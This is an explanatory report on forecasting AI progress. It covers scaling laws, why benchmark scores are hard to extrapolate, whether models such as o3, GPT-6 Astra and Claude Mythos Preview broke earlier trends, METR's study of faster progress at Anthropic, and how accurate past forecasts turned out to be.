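OpenAI's coding forecast reached more than 200 times further than the best result from fine-tuning, but it started from small models that could already solve the problems occasionally. Snell and colleagues make the same comparison and say that high-stakes uses may need a longer warning than their method gives. The table also leaves out abilities that nobody thought to test, because each forecaster began with a named task and a way to score it.

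### Why benchmark scores are harder to predict than loss

Multiple-choice tests are among the most common benchmarks, but their scores are hard to extrapolate. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for where the predictable loss turns into an unpredictable score. Across five families of open models and twelve benchmarks, they measured how closely the result on each question tracked training compute.

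Schaeffer and colleagues found that, for about 90 per cent of a set of school science questions, the correlation between compute and the log-probability of the right answer was above 0.75. But a multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. When they took those into account, the share of questions with such a high correlation fell to about 40 per cent. Converting the probabilities into right-or-wrong marks lowered the correlations further.

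Suppose a question has two options, and a small model gives the right one a probability of 2 per cent and the wrong one 1 per cent, with the rest spread over words that aren't options. A larger model gives them 4 and 5 per cent. The right answer has become twice as likely, as a scaling law might predict, but the model now picks the wrong one. To forecast the score, a developer must also predict how the probabilities of the wrong options will change. Schaeffer and colleagues think this may be possible, because these probabilities tend to change along with the right answer's.

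The Brier score didn't help, although it had removed some of the apparent jumps in the 2023 "mirage" paper, which Schaeffer also led. A metric can therefore smooth a curve without making it easier to predict. These correlations are for single questions, however, and averages can be steadier. The researchers cite work by Gadre and colleagues, who found clearer trends when they combined dozens of benchmarks.

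In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined each of the 46 tasks in Gadre's study to see whether its score followed a simple law, changing in a straight line after a standard transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39 per cent, did. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or had no trend.

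The 39 per cent figure shows that irregular results are common on well-known benchmarks. Lourie and colleagues checked how well a curve fits existing results, and a curve that fits well can still mispredict a larger model's results, so the figure is not a success rate for forecasts. It is also not an estimate for AI abilities in general, since all 46 tasks come from one study. Lourie and colleagues stress that better methods could make scaling laws more reliable.

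They also found that small changes in the set-up could change the trend. They compared Gadre's results on ten tasks with those of another group that had used some of the same training text. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one study but closely followed a scaling law in the other. The studies differed in details such as model design, prompts and the number of answer options. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

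Even the text used to measure the loss affected which training data looked better. When Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on ordinary web text, models trained on one collection, RedPajama, seemed to improve faster at answering questions in a conversation than models trained on another, C4. When they measured the same models' loss on computer code, the C4 models seemed to improve faster, although the models' answers had not changed.

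Some of this disagreement may disappear if developers keep the training data constant. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models with the same loss and the same pre-training data had matching abilities, even if their size, architecture or tokenizer differed. This would help explain how OpenAI could predict so far ahead from small models trained in the same way as GPT-4. It also suggests that forecasts will be less reliable when developers change the data between generations.

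### Gains from reinforcement learning and longer running time

None of these tests predicted how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning. This mattered less in 2023, when less of the improvement came from training after pre-training. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, so a forecast of the pre-trained model's scores on those exams would have been about right for the finished model too.

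A developer could fit a separate curve to reinforcement learning by training copies of one model with increasing amounts of compute. But a success rate can't exceed 100 per cent, so the curve must flatten, and its early part may not show at what level. For example, one curve could follow 0.6/(1 + 10/C) and another 0.9/(1 + 16/C), where C is the amount of compute. At 1, 2 and 4 units, the first gives success rates of 5.5, 10 and 17 per cent, and the second gives 5.3, 10 and 18 per cent. Ordinary measurement error would hide the difference, but at 100 units the curves reach 55 and 78 per cent.

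Chance may add to the error. Ganguli and colleagues cite a study of reinforcement learning on Atari games in which results varied widely when only the random seed changed. The effect may be larger or smaller in language models.

Repeated sampling might at least show which tasks a model could learn through reinforcement learning. If the reward depends only on a correct final answer, the model must sometimes find that answer before training can reinforce it. At a success rate of one in 100,000, a run that makes 1,000 attempts at a problem has a 1 per cent chance of producing a success. At one in 1,000, the chance is 63 per cent. Hu and colleagues didn't test this use of their method. A problem that is too hard at first may also become learnable once training on easier ones has improved the model.

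The effect of longer running time is easier to predict when it only means more attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The forecaster needs p for each problem, because an average can mislead. Suppose a model's average success rate is 0.1 per cent. If every problem has that rate, the model will solve about 63 per cent of them given 1,000 attempts at each. If it always solves one problem in 1,000 and never solves the rest, more attempts won't increase the number it solves. Extra attempts are useful only if something, such as a program that tests code, can pick out the correct answer.

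A model can also use extra running time to reason at greater length. Ruan and colleagues used weaker models to predict how much stronger ones would gain on school mathematics problems from chain-of-thought prompting, and from taking a majority vote over five chain-of-thought answers. The predictions were fairly accurate, and the gains from chain-of-thought grew more with model strength than the gains from voting. But they tested only short chains of thought produced by ordinary prompts, and left heavier use of running time to future work.

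## Did the largest jumps of 2024 to 2026 break earlier trends?

A result breaks a trend if it lies well outside the range expected from earlier results. Checking this requires choosing which earlier models to include, where the trend starts and what scale to plot it on. For the largest recent jumps, these choices often determine whether the result counts as a break.

### o3 and the arrival of reasoning models

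In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model trained to work through long chains of steps before answering. Much of its ability came from reinforcement learning and longer running time, which forecasts based on smaller models had mostly left out. Its most striking result was on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies that rule to a new grid.

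Ordinary language models had made almost no progress on these puzzles. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, reported that GPT-3 scored zero in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024. A straight line through those scores would reach about 6 per cent a year later. o3 scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent when it used 172 times as much computation.

The jump looks smaller when o3 is compared with programs built specifically for the puzzles. The best such program scored 55.5 per cent in ARC Prize's 2024 contest, on a separate set of hidden puzzles and with much less computing power. OpenAI had also trained the tested version of o3 on many of the public practice puzzles, so some of the gain may have come from familiarity with the format.

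The size of the jump also depends on cost. Obsolete's *We are in a New Paradigm of AI Progress* reports that o3 cost between $17 and thousands of dollars per puzzle, while people can solve one for $5 to $10. o3 wouldn't have appeared on a chart of the best score available for $10 a puzzle. Prices then fell quickly, and ARC Prize has since verified a score of 98 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 a puzzle.

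On other tests, o3 was less of an outlier. On SWE-bench, which consists of real problems from software projects, the best score had already risen from 4.4 to 55 per cent in the year before o3, or about four points a month. OpenAI reported 72 per cent for o3, so about four months of progress at the earlier pace arrived within a month. This was still a jump, but a forecast based on earlier SWE-bench scores would have been wrong by months, compared with decades for one based on language models' ARC-AGI-1 scores.

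These jumps were barely visible in pre-training losses. In late 2026, OpenAI published these losses for a series of its models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ very little, though the models are almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that the shape of the loss curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it measured the losses on a small amount of text.

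### Testing whether progress sped up

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, tests whether the pace of progress changed, since a single surprising model could be an outlier. It uses four measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The other two are an index built from several mathematics benchmarks and one built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code without outside tools.

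Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It judged each curve by how well it predicted models released after the ones it was fitted to. For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024 and measured the errors on later ones. It then added the next model, fitted the curves again and repeated the test until the data ran out.

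Their main measure was the root mean square error over the following six months. They squared each error, averaged the squares and took the square root, which gives large errors more weight. Two errors of 4 points give a result of 4, while errors of 2 and 6 points, which have the same average, give about 4.5. They also tried several ways of preparing the data, because companies now release models more often, which can look like faster progress. They then removed data points to see whether the ranking of the curves changed.

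Progress sped up on three of the four measures: the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Across all three, two separate straight lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted individual measures nearly as well, so the study supports a speed-up but does not establish the new growth rate.

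Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no speed-up, and a single straight line predicted them best. Developers may have gained less there because their reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such restricted conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect. The three measures on which progress did speed up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. Progress on tasks with less clear answers may not have accelerated as much.

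These results don't mean that anyone could have predicted the change. In mid-2024 there were no public reasoning models, so nobody could have fitted the second line. A forecaster could have used the new trend only after its first few points had appeared.

### How the starting date changes the forecast

Even with a single measure, the forecast depends on where the trend starts. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known series of time horizons. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated how long the horizon took to double over several periods. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. If the horizon keeps doubling at the same rate, a year later it will be 12 × 2^(365/d) hours, where d is the doubling time in days:

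| Models included in the trend | Doubling time | Horizon a year after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 44 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 83 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 206 hours |

A 100-hour horizon for a model in early 2027 would be more than twice as long as the long trend implies and less than half as long as the short one implies. People could therefore use METR's data to call the same model either a leap or a slowdown.

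No rule determines which period is right. A long one includes years when developers used different methods, while a short one contains few models, so one unusual result can change the slope. Later corrections also matter more for short periods. In March 2026, METR corrected an error, which lowered its values for recent models by up to 20 per cent and would make recent growth look somewhat slower.

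### FrontierMath Tier 4 and the shape of a score

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from experts, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent of a corrected set of 43, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The correction can't explain the gain, since the 42 problems Astra solved would be 84 per cent of the original 50.

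The earlier pace of progress on FrontierMath implied a much smaller rise. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) gives a leading score of about 10 per cent at the start of 2025 and about 25 per cent in October, or about 20 points a year. At that pace, a score of 5 per cent would rise to less than 30 per cent by September 2026.

Even that modest slope depends on the starting score. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 solved 25 per cent of FrontierMath, up from about 2 per cent for earlier models. If OpenAI's figure is the baseline, there was no progress in the first ten months of 2025.

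A straight line is also the wrong shape for a percentage, which can't rise above 100. Epoch AI builds its mathematics index with a better one, an S-shaped curve σ that rises from 0 to 1. The method gives a model's probability of solving a question as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a sets how steeply success rises with ability. The probability is one half when ability matches difficulty.

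As with exact-match scoring, steady general progress could produce such a jump. The best ECI score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch AI's estimate of the trend since late 2024 is 14 points a year, so Astra was only slightly ahead of it. Now imagine a test of equally hard questions on which a model at 150 scores 5 per cent and a model at 167 scores 97.6 per cent:

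| General ability | Score on the imagined test |
|---|---|
| 150 | 5% |
| 155 | 27% |
| 160 | 72% |
| 165 | 95% |
| 167 | 97.6% |

If the ECI rose at a steady 16 points a year, the score would go from 27 to 72 per cent in less than four months. This is only an illustration, because the real Tier 4 problems differ in difficulty, but it shows how Tier 4 scores could break a straight-line trend while the ECI stayed close to its own trend.

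In July 2025, a forecaster had a single score of 5 per cent, which gives one point on the curve but not its slope. If the curve were half as steep, a model at 167 would score 59 per cent instead of 97.6, so even a perfect forecast of general ability would have left the Tier 4 score very uncertain.

### Claude Mythos Preview: one company or the whole field?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and drew attention to its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, already had two trend lines, one faster than the other, for the length of cyber tasks that AI systems could complete on their own. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), it reported that Mythos Preview exceeded both.

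In its red-team post on the model, Anthropic attributes these skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and says it did not explicitly train the model for them. Training on related work could still have contributed, since a model that learns to find and fix bugs also learns much of what an attacker needs. A model can therefore gain a dangerous ability as a side effect of learning a useful one. In this case, the two abilities are so similar that developers had reason to look for the dangerous one.

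The size of the break in general ability depends on which developers' earlier models are included in the comparison. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, to compare Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6, which was announced about two months earlier. The post converts the gain into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, which would rise from 12 hours to 87.

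The 87-hour figure is inferred from benchmark scores, and METR's direct measurement can't confirm it. METR put the horizon at "at least 16 hours", which is as far as its tasks can reliably measure. Starting from a 12-hour model two months earlier, METR's slow trend implies about 15 hours and its fast trend about 19. A horizon of 87 hours would be far above both, but METR's measurement is also compatible with 19. Anthropic's system card gives some support for a longer horizon, because Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that required more than 40 hours, but three tasks are too few to settle the matter.

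A model can break its developer's trend without breaking the trend across all developers, which tracks only the highest score so far. Suppose a developer's best model scores 150 in February, while a rival's model holds the record at 156. The developer usually gains 1 point a month, and the record rises by 1.25 points a month. In April the developer releases a model that scores 159, a gain of 9 points when its own trend implied 2. The record has risen by only 3 points, close to the 2.5 implied by the trend across all developers.

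In the example, most of the company's gain is catching up with systems that already existed. That changes little for a policymaker who wants to know what the best available system can do, but it matters a great deal to someone who has to judge whether the company's safety work can keep pace with its models.

The industry-wide trend may still speed up later. If the company keeps improving faster than its rivals, it will set each new record, and its pace will become the industry's. Benjamin Todd describes a similar problem with revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* In the first three months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew at a rate that would multiply it by 81 over a full year. As Anthropic's share of the industry's revenue rises, the total grows faster even if no single company's growth speeds up. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep growing so fast once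 it can no longer take customers from OpenAI.

### Faster progress at Anthropic since October 2025

METR had unusually good access to evidence on this question. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, its researchers studied Anthropic's internal data and conducted about 15 interviews with staff. They published their findings on 5 November. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the findings at length.

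METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It concluded more broadly that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. According to an Associated Press story in La Nación, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR wrote that Anthropic had made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

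This result depends on models that outsiders can't use. Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at released models can argue for a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no other change in the rate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three newer models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 but hadn't released. METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 when it included unreleased models, compared with 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5.

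The difference between a one-off step and a faster rate matters more as time passes. Suppose a company gains 12 points a year. After nine months, a one-off step of 9 points and a doubling of the rate would each give a total gain of 18 points. After three years, the step would give 45 points and the doubled rate 72. An outsider would need several more releases to tell them apart, whereas Anthropic's staff can use the models they haven't released.

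The comparison also depends on the earlier period. METR warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the typical rate were 25 per cent higher, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, more than halfway through METR's earlier period, so part of the speed-up could be the industry-wide change that Epoch AI found. METR adds that AECI covers tasks with easily checked answers, so it may overstate progress on messier work.

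### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR's subjective and very uncertain estimate is that AI tools account for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. This is a share of the increase in pace, not of all progress. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 2, AI tools would have supplied 0.8 of the increase, and the pace would have reached 1.2 without them. METR says that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the speed-up began.

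METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the faster progress. Anthropic was still increasing its training compute, but the rate of increase hadn't risen enough to explain it. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* mentions another input, hiring, as a possible contributor. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano argue that inputs explain much of the gain. If a company doubles its research staff and its output doubles, each researcher is no more productive than before.

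The effect of AI assistance is hard to separate from the effect of spending, because AI agents are expensive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how much AI the company's own researchers used in October 2026. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. The faster research may well be due to AI, but a company that couldn't afford this much computation wouldn't get the same benefit.

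Evidence from Anthropic's staff weakly supports METR's estimate. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said they worked about 12 times as productively as they would without AI. METR gave these answers little weight, because people had put little effort into them and one person's gain doesn't produce an equal gain for the company. The METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) instead used the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors merged per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He calculated from this that total output per researcher had more than doubled, provided the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. Even if he is right, doubling each researcher's output wouldn't necessarily double progress, since researchers also need computing power to run their experiments.

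Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Xataka, the missing material includes estimates of the speed-up in training, a breakdown of progress by compute, data and algorithms, and forecasts for future models. Anthropic also removed the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. METR says it saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the study and it isn't confident in the result.

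Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing the exact causes could help other developers go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks". An independent account remains useful because METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that it "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

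### A smaller increase at OpenAI

OpenAI reported a much smaller change in November. On its internal version of the ECI, its models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. These figures come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The increase is 17 per cent, compared with the roughly 90 per cent METR found at Anthropic. OpenAI cautions that its models score higher on its own version of the index than on Epoch AI's, so some of the difference may not reflect a change in pace.

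But the choice of baseline also makes OpenAI's increase look small. Epoch AI's average includes much of the time since August 2025, so the faster months help raise the baseline they are compared with. Suppose the two indexes were interchangeable and progress averaged 14 points a year over two years. If the second year's progress was 16.4 points, the first year's must have been 11.6, and the increase between them would be about 40 per cent.

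METR compared Anthropic with its own past, whereas readers will naturally compare OpenAI's figure with the pace of the best models from all companies. Both findings could be correct. For example, a company that went from 8 to 15 points a year would be improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, but still slightly slower than the pace OpenAI reports. However, the companies' in-house indexes differ, so nobody can compare the two rates with much confidence.

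When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called recent progress "surprisingly slow" and predicted "extremely significant improvements in the medium term", as The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"* reports. Epoch AI's index had by then shown roughly steady growth for a year and a half, which can disappoint someone who expected growth to speed up.

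OpenAI's figures for research work rose faster than its index. Between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that its agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to the agents, so these figures don't measure the models alone. A doubled success rate also doesn't show that progress kept up with METR's fast trend. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of research task OpenAI's agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

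## How well did forecasters anticipate recent AI progress?

Many forecasts of AI capabilities can now be checked because their target dates have passed. Between 2021 and 2026, most prominent forecasts of benchmark scores were too low, and AI systems reached some scores years earlier than predicted. Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate, and progress was slower than some scenarios described.

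### What a missed forecast proves

A forecaster is calibrated if the things they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time, and the same holds for every other probability. One forecast is not enough to judge calibration. Someone who correctly gives each of 25 unrelated events a 4 per cent chance should expect one of them to happen on average, and has a 64 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

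Repeated misses in the same direction are harder to explain as bad luck than a single miss. A median forecast is one the forecaster thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low. If eight unrelated median forecasts are unbiased, the chance that all eight turn out too low is one in 256.

AI forecasting questions are usually related, though. A better training method can raise scores in mathematics, programming and science in the same year, so eight low forecasts may all come from one mistake. Errors in the same direction over several years and across different groups of forecasters are more convincing evidence of bias than many misses from a single year.

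### Early forecasts about mathematics

In August 2021, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI performance on four benchmarks. One of them, MATH, consists of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and the best model at the time solved 6.9 per cent of them. The forecasters expected a best score of 12.7 per cent in mid-2022 and 52 per cent in mid-2025. Google's Minerva scored 50.3 per cent at the end of June 2022, nearly the score they had expected three years later.

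The forecasts for MMLU were also too low, but those for a fourth benchmark, which tested whether image classifiers could withstand pictures altered to fool them, were too high. The forecasters were furthest off on the task where language models were improving fastest.

The Forecasting Research Institute held a larger tournament in 2022 with 89 superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and 80 experts in AI and other fields. One question asked when an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The median superforecaster expected this in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-level scores in July 2025.

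In a review of the tournament's accuracy, the institute reported that superforecasters had given this result a 2.3 per cent chance by 2025, and experts 8.6 per cent. Across the Olympiad question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10 per cent, and experts about 25 per cent. Four related questions aren't enough to show which group forecasts AI better in general. But these were different people from Steinhardt's forecasters, and they made the same kind of mistake a year later.

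### The forecasts of 2025 and 2026

The institute now surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about once a month. The panel started with about 340 experts from universities, AI companies and policy organisations, along with 60 superforecasters. The institute also surveys about 1,400 members of the public for comparison.

One question concerned the 80 per cent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. The panel expected the best model to reach about 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May 2026, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, slightly below the forecast with almost eight months left in the year.

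Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared superforecasters, experts, company leaders and himself over 18 months. He had joined the panel in August 2025, so he could include his own forecasts:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
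| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026; the average forecast was well below this | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Panel: about 3.4 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

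Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that experts did better but still underestimated it. He counts three of his own five formal forecasts as within his stated range and two as much too low.

The largest error concerned unsolved mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would first solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of these, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. Mathematicians have not yet validated it, and doing so could take years. In November, Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reported that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved another, the Riemann Hypothesis, in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Even if both proofs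 are flawed, Todd says AI had solved hundreds of lesser open problems by October. He had given AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving a major one by December 2027, because he expected it to do worse on problems that need new ideas than on hard problems with known answers.

These results show a bias towards slow forecasts, but the comparison probably exaggerates it. Several of the questions run to the end of 2026. A forecast for that date is proved too low as soon as the result passes it, but can't be proved too high until the year ends. Scoring these questions in October therefore catches more of the forecasts that are too low than of those that are too high. Todd's revenue forecast for the leading AI companies, a median of $225 billion by the end of 2026, may still turn out too high.

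The choice of questions also affects how accurate forecasters appear. Two of the five questions in the table are about benchmarks with answers that a program can check, an area where developers have made some of their fastest gains. Todd notes that most forecasters, including him, expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and they were right. Someone who scored only questions about these economic effects would find little sign of underestimation.

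### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Todd finds that company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months took six to 18 months to arrive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code by some point between June and September 2025. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* judged in late 2025 that this hadn't come true.

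The same post shows how hard such statements can be to score. Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI", matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Its wording elsewhere ranged from "we expect" to "could", so the post had to assume that the company meant a probability of about 50 per cent. The post also had to spell out what such a system would be able to do, including running AI research with virtually no human help, and set mid-2027 as the point when the prediction would clearly have failed. Redwood Research gave the prediction about a 6 per cent chance of coming true.

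The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a good forecasting record. In a 2021 essay he tried to describe the next five years of AI, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists the essay's misses. He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and the US to limit chip exports to China in 2024, but both happened in 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen. The list is not an independent assessment, since Scott Alexander, who wrote it, also helped write *AI 2027*.

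In *AI 2027*, AI systems take over programming and then AI research during 2027, and far surpass human ability by early 2028. Many readers inferred from the title that its authors thought this more likely than not by then. At publication, Kokotajlo's median for the start of this rapid take-off was 2028, and his mode, the single most likely year, was 2027. A mode can come well before a median. For example, if someone gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance and each of the following eight years 10 per cent, the mode is 2027 and the median falls at the end of 2030. Alexander suggested treating the scenario as faster than about 80 per cent of the possibilities.

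In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of actual progress with the AI 2027 scenario. In February they estimated that progress on quantitative measures was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted, so developments that the scenario expected to take a year were taking about 18 months. The estimate depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by category gave 58 to 66 per cent, while counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. By August they put the pace at roughly 70 to 90 per cent.

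The scenario was too slow on at least one measure, revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion by Todd's figures. It also contained errors that a measure of pace can't capture. For example, it had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, but there was no sign of this.

Naam thinks that even forecasters who got the benchmarks right have overestimated what AI can do in practice. He says that *AI 2027*, like METR-based extrapolations, overestimates the length of real research tasks that AI can handle at OpenAI and Google. Benchmarks favour well-defined tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, so a forecaster can underestimate benchmark scores while overestimating usefulness.

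Other forecasters moved their dates later during 2025. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, the median date for the first general AI system moved from about 2031 at the end of 2024 to about 2033 a year later. We don't yet know which date is closer, because the event hasn't happened. The move shows that informed people didn't think AI progressed unexpectedly fast in 2025, although some of them underestimated that year's benchmark scores.

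### How one study moved the AI Futures Project

In 2025, the AI Futures Project also moved its predicted dates later, and then moved them earlier. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced a model that put the full automation of programming three to five years later than the previous model did. A major reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less in the years before full automation.

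The project publishes dates for several milestones. An "automated coder" is an AI so good that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A "superhuman AI researcher" is a more demanding milestone, at which the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The project's two most established forecasters, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, gave these medians:

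| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| Before METR's study | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| After METR's study | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

New measurements were only part of the reason for the April change. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimated doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80 per cent time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

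Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. They assume that uplift minus 1, the gain over working without AI, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for the gain, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

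The date is very sensitive to these inputs. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. If the uplift in August was already 4, as the staff estimated in April, a five-month doubling time would give September 2027. The researchers found it encouraging that three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, produced similar dates in the full model. But the methods shared much of that model, so an error in the shared parts could affect all three dates.

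METR's study of Anthropic in November suggested that AI was already accelerating research much more than the model had predicted. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the study to calculate that AI had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. This fits METR's figures, since 80 per cent of an increase of 0.9 is about 0.7. Three months earlier, even the project's most aggressive model-based forecast, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November 2026 at less than 4 per cent.

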